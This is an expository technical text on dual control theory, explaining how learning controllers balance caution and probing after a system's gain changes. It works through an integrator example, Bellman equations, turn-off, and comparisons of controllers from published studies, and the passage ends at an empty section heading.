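# Caution and probing in learning agents after a change in dynamics

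## Controlling a system whose behaviour has changed

Dual control is the part of control theory that studies how to run a system while still learning how it responds. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced the idea. It is called "dual" because each action both moves the system and produces evidence about the rules the system follows. These two functions can conflict. A pilot with a damaged rudder who flies gently won't learn how much steering is left, but pressing the pedals hard enough to find out risks losing the aircraft. The conflict is worst just after a change, when the agent is still confident in a model that is now wrong.

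### A running example

Almost everything that matters about the problem appears in one line:

y(t+1) = y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the state at step t, which the agent must keep near zero. The input u(t) is the agent's action, and e(t) is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The parameter b is a fixed feature of the system's rules. Engineers also call it the gain because it converts an input into an effect. For example, y could be the height of the water in a tank relative to a mark, u the setting of a valve, and b the change in water height per unit of valve setting. The agent knows the whole equation except for b, which has just changed.

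Engineers call this system an integrator because, with no input, it adds up the disturbances acting on it. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, used an integrator with unknown gain as the test case for a range of controllers, and it is the test case here too.

The cost of each step here is y², so large deviations are penalized much more than small ones. An agent that knew b would choose u = −y/b, which cancels the current deviation and leaves only the next step's noise. Its average cost would be σ² per step, the lowest any controller can achieve. Regret is the total cost an agent accumulates above that benchmark. A safety limit is a separate requirement, for instance that y must stay between −10σ and 10σ so that the tank doesn't overflow or run dry. An experiment that adds to regret now can still lower the total by improving later control, but later control can't undo a breach of the safety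 limit. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty in any single, ongoing trial, where nobody resets the system to a familiar state after a mistake and the controller therefore has to limit its exploration to avoid disaster.

### Why a fixed rule fails

The ordinary remedy for uncertainty is feedback. Suppose the agent always applies u = −k·y for some fixed number k. The system then becomes

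y(t+1) = (1 − b·k)·y(t) + e(t)

and deviations die away whenever b·k lies between 0 and 2. This is quite forgiving. With k = 1, the same rule works for any gain from just above 0 to just below 2, and the agent need not know which.

Suppose instead that b changes sign, from 1 to −1, as if someone had reconnected the valve backwards. The factor 1 − b·k becomes 2, so the deviation doubles at every step. Starting from σ, it passes the limit of 10σ in four steps. Reversing the sign of k would stabilise this system but destabilise the old one, so no single k works for both. Setting k to zero stops the doubling, but then nothing pulls y back and it wanders.

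Åström points out that an integrator shifts a steady oscillation by a quarter of a cycle if its gain is positive and by three quarters if it is negative. This difference of half a cycle is too large for strong fixed feedback, which can tolerate an uncertainty of less than a quarter of a cycle at the frequencies where it acts strongly.

The same problem arises in systems more complex than a single tank. Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, considered systems with many state variables in which the effect of the inputs is known except for its sign, and only the overall strength α with which the state carries over from one step to the next is known. If α exceeds 1, deviations grow without control, and no fixed linear controller can stabilise every system in the family, but a controller that learns from its data can. In the worst case, even the best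 learning controller amplifies disturbances by a factor of α + √(1 + α²). At α = 1 this factor is about 2.4, compared with 1 for a controller designed with full knowledge of the dynamics.

A controller can learn without estimating b. Åström describes a rule from the mathematician Roger Nussbaum in which the feedback strength swings between positive and negative, more widely each time, for as long as the deviation persists. It eventually reaches a strength that works. The rule recovered in a simulation that began with the wrong sign, though Åström had to choose the starting conditions carefully. He also warns that it can produce quite violent control actions, which makes it poorly suited to a tank that can overflow.

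### Jumps, drifts and hidden changes

A gain can change in more than one way, and the differences affect what the agent will notice.

In an abrupt change, b jumps to a new value between one step and the next. If the agent is applying sizeable inputs at the time, its predictions are immediately wrong by a wide margin. In a slow drift, such as a valve gradually clogging, the change at each step may be far smaller than the noise. No single observation then looks odd, but an average over a long history no longer describes the current system. Åström simulated a gain that varied tenfold in size and changed sign at step 2000. The controller, which approximated Feldbaum's ideal, had little difficulty and began experimenting well before the sign changed.

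A change stays hidden when it affects a part of the system that is not in use. When u is zero, b drops out of the equation, so its value has no effect on y. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, treats the effect of inputs as the central unknown of dual control because an agent can learn how a system evolves by itself just by watching, but has to apply an input to learn what it does. Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, tested learning agents on a similar problem in mazes with moveable barriers, where a shortcut may open in a corridor that the agent has stopped visiting.

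All of these are changes in dynamics, meaning changes in what actions do. Goals can change as well. In *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026), the best operating point is unknown and moves with the environment, so the controller must estimate it. The objective combines the distance from the output to the estimated optimum with the uncertainty of that estimate, and the uncertainty term gives the controller a reason to explore. The mathematics is similar, but the danger is different, because an agent that is mistaken about its target can still steer and return to where it was, while one that is mistaken about b may make matters worse when it tries to correct itself. The discussion below covers changes in dynamics, with the goal and the safety limit held fixed.

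### How the agent updates its belief

The agent's belief about b is a probability distribution, which a mean m (the best estimate) and a variance P (the uncertainty around it) usually summarise. After applying an input u, the agent sees the state move by some amount z, which equals b·u plus noise. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible b by the probability of seeing z if that b were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the belief and the noise both follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, the new belief is Gaussian too, with

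new m = m + [P·u / (σ² + u²·P)] · (z − m·u)

1 / new P = 1/P + u²/σ²

The term z − m·u is the surprise, the difference between what happened and what the agent expected. The factor in square brackets sets how far a surprise moves the estimate. It is small when P is small, so an agent that is confident in its estimate changes it little after a surprise.

The second equation does not contain z, so the next variance depends only on the present variance and the input. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) builds on this feature. The agent can therefore calculate, before it acts, how certain each possible action would leave it. The agent learns nothing about b from an input of zero. Because the information grows with the square of the input, a cautious agent that uses inputs one tenth the size needs a hundred steps to learn as much as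 it would from one full-sized input.

This is the dual effect, which *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) defines as the property that a control can affect the estimation as well as the state. *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Tse, 1974) describes an uncertain system without this property, the standard problem in which the system is linear, its rules are known and only the measurements and disturbances are random. The agent's future uncertainty is then the same whatever it does, so it has no reason to experiment. When b is unknown, the agent's actions can change its future uncertainty, which can give it a reason to experiment.

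### Making room for change

The equations above assume that b is constant. Each observation can only shrink P, so after a long period without change the agent is nearly certain of b's value and hardly responds to evidence that b has changed.

Suppose σ = 1 and long experience has left an agent with m = 1 and P = 0.01. The gain flips to −1 when y is 2. For simplicity, we ignore the noise and assume the agent chooses inputs as if its estimate were exact. It applies u = −2, expecting to reach 0, but reaches 4. Because P is so small, this large prediction error lowers the estimate only from 1 to 0.92. The agent then applies even larger inputs in the wrong direction and reaches 8.3, then 21.6, well past the limit of 10. An agent with the same initial estimate but more uncertainty about it, P = 1, also reaches 4 on the first step, but the same error moves its estimate to −0.6. Its estimate has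 the right sign after one observation, and the next states are −2.7 and 0.1.

One way for an agent to preserve some doubt about b is to add a small amount q to the variance P before each update, which amounts to assuming that b takes a small random step each time. Åström models drift this way, by adding random terms to the equations for the parameters, and Klenske and Hennig note that their own method could handle changing parameters through similar additions. With q added, P no longer shrinks towards zero but settles where each observation removes as much variance as q adds. That level depends on the size of the agent's inputs. With q = 0.01 and inputs about as large as the noise, P levels off near 0.1. With inputs a tenth of that size it levels off near 1, and an agent whose best estimate of b is 1 cannot then be sure that b is positive. If the agent applies no input at all, P grows by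 q at every step without limit.

The other way is to discard old data. An agent can keep only its most recent observations, or it can multiply the old information 1/P by a factor slightly below one before adding the new. A factor of 0.95 gives a memory of roughly twenty steps. This multiplication is in effect variance inflation again, with the added variance proportional to the existing variance. Optimal control theory also leads to forgetting. In *On optimal control of Markov processes*, Feldbaum (1962) studied systems whose characteristics vary at random and found that the optimal controller both stores new information and lets obsolete information decay. More recently, Kjellqvist's *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* presents a related controller for an integrator when only the size of its deviation can be measured. The strength of the feedback is fixed in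 advance, while its sign is "learned, forgotten, and relearned online".

Both devices suit drift better than jumps. A q large enough to follow a sudden reversal makes the estimate jittery the rest of the time, so an agent that expects jumps does better to keep a small constant probability that b has been replaced altogether, and to widen its belief sharply when a surprising observation makes that likely. None of these methods detects a change in a part of the system that the agent is not using. Inflation increases the agent's uncertainty about that part over time, but the agent must still apply an input to find out what has happened there.

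### Feldbaum's question

In 1960 Feldbaum compared problems in communication theory with problems in automatic control, and asked how to design a controller that is optimal in the statistical sense. He then derived the general formulas in *Dual control theory. II* (Feldbaum, 1960). In the terms used here, the problem is to find the input that minimises the expected cost over the whole remaining run, given that the input also determines what the agent will know when it makes later choices.

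Most controllers learn from the past without anticipating that they will learn more. Tse calls this "accidental" learning. The alternative is "deliberate" learning, in which the controller chooses its actions partly for what they will reveal. A probe is an input, or part of one, that serves to gain information.

In principle, one can find the best input at each point by treating the belief as part of the state, which gives the running example the three coordinates y, m and P, and working backwards from the final step, but the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed the optimal law for the constant-gain version of the running example, and even that case raised numerical problems that needed review. For a gain that varies over time, Cervin (1998), in *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic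 Programming*, used an approximation instead, which still performed much better than controllers that did not plan to learn.

Dual control involves the same trade-off between exploration and exploitation as reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward. Klenske and Hennig treat dual control and Bayesian reinforcement learning as two names for one idea. Much of reinforcement learning, though, explores by simpler means, such as a bonus for trying uncertain options. These can work well when the same task restarts many times under unchanged rules. According to *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026), dual control differs by explicitly valuing exploration through its effect on future uncertainty and performance. That makes it the more natural framework for an agent that has a single run on a single system and must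 not cross a set limit.

Feldbaum's question left out the limit and the possibility of getting help. When both are included, an agent that suspects its gain has changed has four options. It can hold back, applying little or no input. This gives it only limited time, because the water level then wanders with the noise and, starting from zero, will more likely than not cross the 10σ limit within a hundred steps. It can probe. An input of 2σ reveals a good deal about whether the gain is 1 or −1 and does little harm near the middle of the tank, but at a level of 9σ a push in the wrong direction causes an overflow. It can ask someone who may know which way the valve now turns, though the level keeps drifting until the answer comes. Or it can give up the task and use a fallback, such as shutting off the tank, provided that the fallback still works under the new rules. The right choice depends on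 facts the agent has not yet learned.

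## Certainty-equivalent, cautious and probing controllers

An agent that keeps the tank running while it is unsure of b must choose how large an input to apply at each step. Its uncertainty makes a large input both riskier and more informative. A certainty-equivalent controller ignores both effects, a cautious controller considers only the risk, and a probing controller weighs the risk against the information.

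### Two ways to use an uncertain estimate

If an agent whose belief about b has mean m and variance P applies the input u at state y, the expected square of the next state is

(y + m·u)² + P·u² + σ²

The first term is the squared deviation that the best estimate predicts. The second comes from the error in that estimate. Because the input multiplies this error, the second term grows with the square of the input. The third term is noise.

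A certainty-equivalent controller leaves out the second term. It sets the predicted deviation to zero, which gives

u = −y/m

This is the ideal input for a known gain, with the estimate in place of the truth. A cautious controller minimises the whole expression. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −m·y / (m² + P)

which is the certainty-equivalent input multiplied by m²/(m² + P). That factor is close to 1 when the estimate is large compared with its uncertainty and close to 0 when it is small.

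Take y = 1, m = 0.1, P = 1 and σ² = 1. The agent estimates that the gain is slightly positive, but assigns only a 54% probability to its being positive at all. The certainty-equivalent input is −10, because a small estimated gain requires a large input, and the expected cost of the next step is 0 + 100 + 1 = 101. The cautious input is about −0.099, and the expected cost is about 1.99. This is much lower, but mostly because the cautious controller barely acts. An input of zero would give an expected cost of 2.

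Klenske and Hennig note that certainty-equivalent control often overshoots badly at the beginning of a run or after the parameters change, when the estimate is least reliable. But the agent learns a lot from its large inputs. An input of −10 cuts the variance from 1 to about 0.01, while the cautious input leaves it at 0.99, so the cautious agent faces almost the same problem at the next step. If this continues, the result is turn-off, a loop in which weak inputs and high uncertainty sustain each other. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture course at the Technical University of Denmark, Ritschel (2026) concludes that cautious control suits systems with constant or nearly constant parameters and is unsuitable for time-varying systems in general.

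### Anticipating what an input will reveal

Neither controller considers what it will learn next. Tse calls such controllers feedback policies: they use past measurements and the statistics of those measurements, and nothing about measurements still to come. A closed-loop policy also takes into account which measurements will arrive later and how noisy they will be. It can't see their values, but it can calculate how much they are likely to reveal. In the running example the variance update from earlier already does this. Solved for the new variance, P′, it reads

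P′ = P·σ² / (σ² + P·u²)

Bar-Shalom and Tse distinguish the two kinds of policy by whether the controller "anticipates" that the loop will be closed in the future.

An open-loop feedback controller plans a whole sequence of inputs assuming that no more data will come, applies the first, takes a new measurement and plans again. Replanning at every step isn't enough to make this policy closed-loop, because each plan ignores what the controller will learn from later measurements. With one step left, it is the same as the cautious controller.

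Anticipation can help only where inputs have a dual effect. *Dual MPC for Active Learning of Nonparametric Uncertainties* (Baltussen, Heemels and Katriniok, 2025) gives the current formal definition: a control policy has the dual effect if it can change, with non-zero probability, the variance or a higher central moment of a state variable. Unknown parameters count as state variables here. By this definition, even the certainty-equivalent rule has a dual effect in the running example, although its formula doesn't take that effect into account.

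### The Bellman equation over beliefs

The best closed-loop policy follows from working backwards. Write V(y, m, P) for the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve from step t to the end of the run, given its state and belief, and V⁺ for the same quantity one step later. The Bellman equation, the central equation of dynamic programming, relates the two:

V(y, m, P) = minimum over u of the expected value of [ y′² + V⁺(y′, m′, P′) ]

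Primes mark next-step values, and the expectation is over the noise and every gain the agent considers possible. V⁺ is zero after the last step. The input u enters the equation through both the next state and the next belief.

With one step left, only y′² remains to be minimized, so the cautious input is optimal. Its cost is P·y²/(m² + P) + σ². With two steps left, the agent must average this formula over the possible outcomes of its first input. Klenske and Hennig explain that this average has no closed form because the new estimate, which depends on the outcome, appears in the denominator. For a single starting point, though, numerical integration is enough. The table shows the result for y = 1, m = 0.1, P = 1 and σ² = 1, assuming that the agent uses the cautious input at the second step.

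| First input | Expected cost, step 1 | Expected cost, step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (certainty-equivalent) | 101 | 1.99 | 103 |
| −0.099 (cautious) | 1.99 | 2.97 | 4.96 |
| −0.5 (approximate optimum) | 2.15 | 2.64 | 4.80 |

The best first input is about five times the cautious one and a twentieth of the certainty-equivalent one. Compared with the cautious input, it increases the loss by 0.16 at the first step and reduces it by 0.33 at the second. The probing results from the minimisation alone, because a smaller variance reduces the loss at the second step.

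Tse lists three obstacles to carrying this calculation further. The information the agent must carry forward is infinite-dimensional or keeps growing with time. The cost-to-go V usually has no explicit formula, so a computer has to store it as a table. The computer would also have to store the best input for every entry. Even when a mean and a covariance matrix describe the belief exactly, a system with three measured state variables and six unknown parameters has 3 + 6 + 21 = 30 coordinates. Using ten values for each coordinate would give a table of 10³⁰ entries.

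Small dual control problems can be solved numerically. In *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang and colleagues treated a problem with one unknown parameter and no moving state, using a grid of 121 values of the mean, 81 of the variance and 401 possible inputs. They replaced the Gaussian prediction error at each step with a two-valued variable that had the same mean and variance. The computed policy stayed within 0.1 of the certainty-equivalent input over much of the belief space. It used clearly larger inputs when the estimate was small and its variance large, because ordinary operation produces little information there. For the integrator with a time-varying gain, Cervin used a function built from Gaussian bumps instead of a table, and alternated between improving the policy and improving its estimated cost.

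A different formulation can also make the equation solvable. A minimax controller guards against the worst combination of parameters and disturbances rather than averaging over a belief. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer derives an explicit solution for linear systems with a single input. Earlier explicit solutions covered only an unknown sign, but this one allows the input's effect to be anything in a bounded set, provided the controller could stabilise each resulting system if it knew which one it faced. The drawback is that a minimax controller ignores how likely the worst case is.

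### When information is worth paying for

In the running example, caution and probing are hard to separate because uncertainty about b raises the expected cost of a large input and also makes that input useful for learning b. Wang, Colin and colleagues, in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, studied a problem that separates them. Each step has cost (u + θ)² + θ², where u is the input and θ is an unknown number, so the best input is −θ. After each input the agent observes θ·u plus noise of variance 1. The certainty-equivalent input is the negative of the belief's mean. It also minimizes the expected cost of the current step, so there is no reason for caution.

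With two steps to go, and m and P now describing the belief about θ, the optimal first input minimises

(u + m)² + P / (1 + P·u²)

The first term is smallest at the certainty-equivalent input. The second is the variance that will remain at the next step, which a large input in either direction reduces. With m = 0.1 and P = 2, the certainty-equivalent input is −0.1 and the optimum is about −0.76, which lowers the expected regret over the two steps from 3.96 to 3.36. With m = 5 and the same variance, the certainty-equivalent input of −5 already reduces the variance to 0.04, so probing would gain almost nothing more.

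For longer runs, the researchers reapplied the two-step solution at every step. They compared it with certainty-equivalent control and four other exploration rules over ten steps in twelve settings. The method did well, but they caution that no approximate method is sure to beat the others over long horizons.

The remaining variance appears in that formula for a general reason. If an input will reduce the variance by η, the agent's next estimate has variance η when predicted beforehand, because the new data will move it. Suppose the future cost is m² + λP, where m is the estimate and P is the remaining variance. Reducing P by η lowers λP by λη but raises the expected value of m² by η, so information lowers the expected future cost only if λ exceeds 1. In the problem just described, λ is 2, so each unit of variance removed lowers that cost by one unit.

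Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, turn this into a general test for problems of this kind, assuming that the future-cost function J(m, P) is smooth. Learning leaves the expected future cost unchanged exactly when

∂J/∂P = ½ · ∂²J/∂m²

at every belief. This is the heat equation, with variance in the role of time. When it holds, the certainty-equivalent input is optimal for that step even though the input does affect uncertainty. The equation holds when the future cost equals the average, over the agent's belief, of what the cost would be if it knew the parameter. In that case knowing the parameter would save nothing on average.

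In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse argued that certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel later found a subtle error in the "only if" part and gave a counterexample, as Wang and colleagues recount. The dual effect makes probing possible, but whether probing is worthwhile depends on the cost function.

The test also allows information to have negative value, in which case λ is below 1 and the computed input is smaller than the certainty-equivalent one. The true optimal cost can't give information negative value, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. A controller that uses an approximate cost function can make this error and so avoid useful evidence.

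### One formula for all three controllers

Control engineers often skip the Bellman equation and adjust the one-step cost. Ritschel presents a family of controllers that contains all three types. For the running example, with σ² = 1, the input minimises

(y + m·u)² − ρ·P·u²

and the solution is

u = −m·y / (m² − ρ·P)

With ρ = −1 this is the cautious controller and with ρ = 0 the certainty-equivalent one. When ρ is positive, the controller uses a larger input than either, which makes it a probing controller. The extra term rewards information, because the ratio of the present variance to the next one is 1 + P·u². (If the first term is the full expected square, which already contains P·u², each of these values of ρ rises by one.)

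Suppose the agent has a fairly good estimate, with y = 1, m = 1 and P = 0.1. The three controllers are then nearly interchangeable. The cautious input is −0.91, the certainty-equivalent input is −1 and the probing input with ρ = 1 is −1.11. In the same order, the expected costs of the next step are 1.09, 1.10 and 1.14, and the remaining variances are 0.092, 0.091 and 0.089.

The formula fails when the estimate is poor, because it has a minimum only if m² is greater than ρ·P. Otherwise the reward for information grows faster than the penalty for missing the target, and the formally best input is infinite. At m = 0.1 and P = 1, ρ must be below 0.01, and even ρ = 0.005 gives an input of −20. The family helps show how the three controllers relate, but it gives no sensible probe just after a change, when an agent may need one most.

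### What caution and probing contribute

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) approximated the Bellman equation more closely. For each candidate input, their method predicts the next state and computes a sequence of later inputs as if nothing were uncertain. It then expands the cost to second order around the resulting path, assuming that later corrections will use later data. The expected cost separates into three parts.

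The deterministic part is the cost along the predicted path. The caution part comes from uncertainty that the present input can't remove, such as future noise and what the agent doesn't know now. The input still affects how much that uncertainty matters. In the running example, a larger input increases P·u². The probing part is the uncertainty that will remain when the agent makes its later decisions, weighted by the approximate value of information. A stronger input can reduce this part. The controller minimises the sum, so it probes only as far as the probing part falls by at least as much as the other two rise.

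To test the method, they used a system with two inputs to choose:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + c + noise

The state starts at its target of zero, a constant push c drives it away, and only b is unknown. The cost is half the weighted sum of the squared states and inputs. In Case I, a is 0.7, c is 3.5, and the belief about b has mean −0.5 and variance 0.5. The deterministic part of the cost is lowest when the first input is 2.53. The caution part rises steeply as that input increases, while the probing part falls slowly, so the sum of the three parts is lowest at 1.33.

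With only two inputs, the optimum can also be computed, because the second input has a known formula and a computer can search over the first. Each evaluation averaged 10,000 simulated runs, with the true gain drawn from the belief for each run. The table gives the first input, then the average cost, for three of the seven cases.

| Case | Certainty-equivalent | Open-loop feedback | Their closed-loop method | Optimum |
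|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2.53; 18.158 | 1.71; 17.239 | 1.33; 17.350 | 1.63; 17.230 |
| IV | 0; 24.10 | 0; 24.10 | 2.40; 18.70 | 1.67; 17.60 |
| VII | 0.34; 0.656 | 0.49; 0.633 | 0.08; 0.681 | 0.85; 0.605 |

In Case I, almost all of the benefit comes from caution. Open-loop feedback, which never plans to learn, comes within 0.01 of the optimum, and this gap is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.09.

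In Case IV the belief about the gain has mean zero, so on average any input has no predicted effect. Every controller in the comparison except the closed-loop one therefore applies zero input, including two learning methods from economics, by MacRae and Chow. With no input the agent learns nothing, so its second input is also zero, and the constant push carries the state to 3.5 and then to about 6. The closed-loop method applies an input without knowing which way the state will move, learns the direction from the result, and corrects at the second step. The optimum has a 27% lower loss than doing nothing, and the closed-loop method achieves more than four fifths of that reduction.

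Case VII puts no cost on the state after the first step, so a controller can experiment with little penalty. The optimal first input is 0.85, larger than that of any other controller compared. The closed-loop method has a first input of 0.08 and the highest cost, although it is the only method with an explicit probing term. Its first input is too small in six of the seven cases and too large in Case IV. In *First Order Dual Control*, Norman (1976) shows how sensitive the approximation is. Removing one group of terms, the covariances between the state and the unknown gain, raised the first input in Case I from 1.33 to about 1.75.

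Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that none of the approximate algorithms was superior. Of these, open-loop feedback had the lowest average in Case I, MacRae's method in Case II, Chow's in Case III and their own in Case IV, though several margins were tiny. They suspected that open-loop feedback did so well because the runs were short, and said that longer runs were necessary to see caution and probing interact. Their method could handle longer runs, and a 20-step problem with three state variables and six unknown parameters took about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108 mainframe. But they lacked the computing time for enough repetitions to compare methods reliably.

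### Probes of the wrong size

Norman ran a longer comparison, with ten steps and 100 simulated runs per case. The agent began with estimates from five earlier observations. The target was zero until the last step, when it jumped to a value that Norman varied. Knowing the gain is valuable when the final target is distant, because the agent has one chance to hit it. The table shows average costs.

| Final target | Parameters known | Certainty-equivalent | Passive, allowing for uncertainty | Norman's active method |
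|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 17.36 | 9.67 | 10.49 |
| 100 | 54 | 1,726 | 3,512 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 4,947 | 161,511 | 83,697 | 5,963 |

When the final target is zero, probing has little benefit, and the active method does slightly worse than the cautious controller, which is passive but allows for uncertainty. When the target is 1,000, the active method's cost is only a fifth above that of an agent that knows the parameters, while the passive controllers do many times worse. Neither passive controller is always better than the other. At a target of 100, the certainty-equivalent controller does better than the cautious one, and in most of the runs Norman examined it had also gathered better data by the final decision.

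A second experiment raised the true gain from 0.1 to 1 and made each state carry over fully into the next, with a final target of 10. Over three batches of runs, the active method had an average cost of 20.5, compared with 15.9 for the passive one. Norman traced the active method's higher cost to runs where the initial estimate of the gain was close to zero. In one such run, the estimate was 0.157 and the active controller chose a first input of −8.1. According to its model, this should have been a modest test, but the input drove the state to −8.4. The cost of that run was 47.7, compared with 12.4 for the passive controller.

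An agent whose system has changed has to choose the size of its probe using the model that the probe is meant to correct. If the gain has grown sixfold since the agent last measured it, a probe based on the old estimate will move the output six times as far as intended. The agent will allow for some of this error only if it keeps a wide enough variance on its estimate. None of the approximations discussed here prevents the error from pushing the output past a safety limit.

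### Practical approximations

Ritschel groups the practical methods by how they modify the cautious controller. The simplest method sets a minimum input size. If the cautious input is smaller than this floor, the controller applies the floor value in the same direction. In the two-step example, a floor of 0.5 happens to give the optimal probe. But the floor stays in place after the agent has learned the gain. With y = 0.1 and a gain known to be 1, an input of −0.1 would cancel the deviation, but the floor forces an input of −0.5, which moves the expected state to −0.4. Ritschel adds that a floor doesn't prevent turn-off and only adds some disturbance when turn-off occurs.

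A limit on uncertainty adapts better. The controller requires the next variance to be at most a fraction α of the present one for as long as the estimate is poor. In the running example this means

u² ≥ σ²·(1/α − 1) / P

With α = 0.8 and P = 1, the input must be at least 0.5σ in magnitude. With P = 4, 0.25σ is enough, because a more uncertain agent can reduce its uncertainty by the same fraction with a smaller input. Once the variance falls below m², Ritschel's version replaces this requirement with a cap on the ratio of the variance to the squared estimate, so an agent that knows its gain well need not keep experimenting.

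An information bonus adds a penalty w·P′ on the variance that will remain and leaves the choice of input to the optimiser. Björn Wittenmark, who has reviewed these methods, writes that such a term must depend on the input the controller is about to choose and must contain information about the quality of the estimates. A penalty on the present variance would not affect the choice, since no input can alter that variance.

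Because P′ never falls below zero, this bonus can't lead to an infinite input, as the family with ρ could, but it can give the cost more than one minimum. When the state is exactly on target, the controller still applies an input if w·P² exceeds m² + P. With m = 0.1 and P = 1, this happens when w exceeds 1.01, and at w = 2 the cost has equal minima at inputs of +0.64 and −0.64. Klenske and Hennig computed a two-step dual cost by sampling and also found a minimum on each side of zero. A search that starts at zero and follows the slope could miss both. The weight w is still a guess about how much future control will benefit.

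Another approach adds a test signal, often a pseudo-random sequence that switches between two values, to the controller's usual input. In the running example, an independent signal with mean zero and variance s adds (m² + P)·s to the expected cost of the next step and, on average, s/σ² to the agent's information, 1/P. The signal needs no forecast of the belief, and it can work well over a long run. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes that certainty-equivalent control with suitably scheduled probing noise achieves sublinear regret on linear systems with quadratic costs, meaning that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. That paper's own controller uses an exploration bonus instead. Such regret results assume fixed dynamics. If the schedule has reduced the noise to almost nothing by the time the gain changes, the signal will reveal the change slowly.

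A controller can also probe in response to past data rather than on a fixed schedule. In *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, Rantzer derives an optimal policy that adds a random component only when past data give too little information about the unknown parameters.

### Dual predictive control

Much recent work builds on model predictive control, in which a controller plans over a short horizon, applies the plan's first input and then plans again. Without further changes, this is a feedback policy for the same reason that open-loop feedback is. Baltussen and colleagues point out that many predictive controllers learn the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a variance at every point. These controllers usually fix the variances before the optimiser chooses its inputs, so the calculation treats all plans as equally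 informative. Recomputing the variances for each candidate plan restores the dual effect but takes more computation.

Even then the controller doesn't necessarily experiment. An earlier version of their controller used the predicted variance only to tighten the limits on the state, which made it cautious. There are two ways to add exploration. Implicit methods approximate the Bellman equation, for instance with a tree of possible future observations and the best response to each, so that minimizing the cost also determines the balance between probing and control. They are complex and take a lot of computation. Explicit methods add a learning term or require a sufficiently varied input. These are easier to combine with limits on the state, but the designer has to decide how much learning to require.

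Baltussen and colleagues set that amount through a budget. Their controller first computes the best plan for the main task. It then searches for the most informative plan whose predicted cost exceeds that of the best plan by no more than an allowance. One limit applies to each step and another to the total over time, and unused allowance carries forward. The budget is easier to set than the weight w because an operator can more readily say how much performance to give up than how much a unit of variance is worth. However, the budget limits only predicted cost, and the model that predicts it may be wrong. The controller relies on a separate backup plan for safety.

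*Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) deals with a car merging into traffic. Future observations aren't available during planning, so the planner predicts its future beliefs from past observations and its planned actions. This takes less computation than a tree of possible observations, and it still lets the planner compare actions by the information they may provide. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* uses the average of an ensemble of estimates as the best guess and their spread as the uncertainty. Its exploration term needs no separate weight, because it comes from expanding the expected squared distance to the unknown optimum.

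*Auto-Optimization with Active Learning in Uncertain Environment* (2025) compares an active predictive controller with one that only exploits its current estimate. In a simulated system with two state variables, the active controller's plausible set, the range of parameter values not yet ruled out, shrank significantly faster, and its output settled at the best operating point with smaller errors. Such a comparison shows that probing can improve results on a given problem, but not how close the controller comes to the best possible balance. Bar-Shalom and Tse could measure that only because their problem had two steps.

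## When passive learning stalls and when it is enough

An agent that runs for thousands of steps may not need to probe, since ordinary operation produces new data at every step. How much it learns from those data depends on the inputs it applies, which depend on what it already believes. In some systems this loop leaves the agent permanently uncertain or wrong, while in others it corrects errors about as fast as any method can.

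### Turn-off

Suppose the cautious agent again has y = 1, m = 0.1, P = 1 and σ² = 1, and the gain drifts with variance 0.05 per step. The agent applies −0.099. Observing the result lowers the variance of its gain estimate to 0.990, and the drift then raises it to 1.040. If the deviation and the estimate stay the same, the next input is −0.095 and the variance rises to 1.081. After about 25 steps, the variance has doubled and the input has halved. Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971) is an early report on this loop.

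In a real run the estimate moves as well. A typical observation here shifts it by about 0.1, which is as large as the estimate, so it may come close to zero within a few steps. The cautious input is proportional to the estimate, so it becomes very small too. Ritschel notes that turn-off usually occurs when the gain or the control signal is small.

Weak control lets the water level wander until a large deviation produces a larger input, but this can happen too late. One cautious input removes at most m²·y² from the variance (with σ² = 1), so learning outpaces a drift of 0.05 only when |m·y| exceeds about 0.22. With m = 0.1, the level must be at least 2.2σ from the mark. With m = 0.02, it must be at least 11σ away, which is beyond the safety limit of 10σ, so the tank overflows or runs dry before the agent's uncertainty starts to fall.

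With the certainty-equivalent input of −10, the variance would be only 0.060 even after the drift. The agent would avoid turn-off, but given its belief about the gain, that single input would have roughly a one-in-three chance of pushing the level past the limit.

Turn-off can also happen to an agent that chooses between a few candidate models. Suppose the gain is either 1 or −1. A common passive method computes the best input for each model and averages these inputs, weighted by each model's probability. When the two models are equally likely, the inputs −y and +y cancel, so the agent does nothing, which can't change the probabilities. *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (Bar-Shalom, 1985) reprints work by Bar-Shalom and Carl Wenk on this kind of problem. They noted that engineers had considered passive multiple-model methods for uses such as the flight control of an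 experimental F-8 aircraft, and that these methods had run into performance difficulties. In their simulations, a controller that anticipated its own learning did significantly better than both the averaging method and a certainty-equivalent one. It needed more computation, but it could estimate in advance whether the improvement would justify the extra computation.

### Bursting

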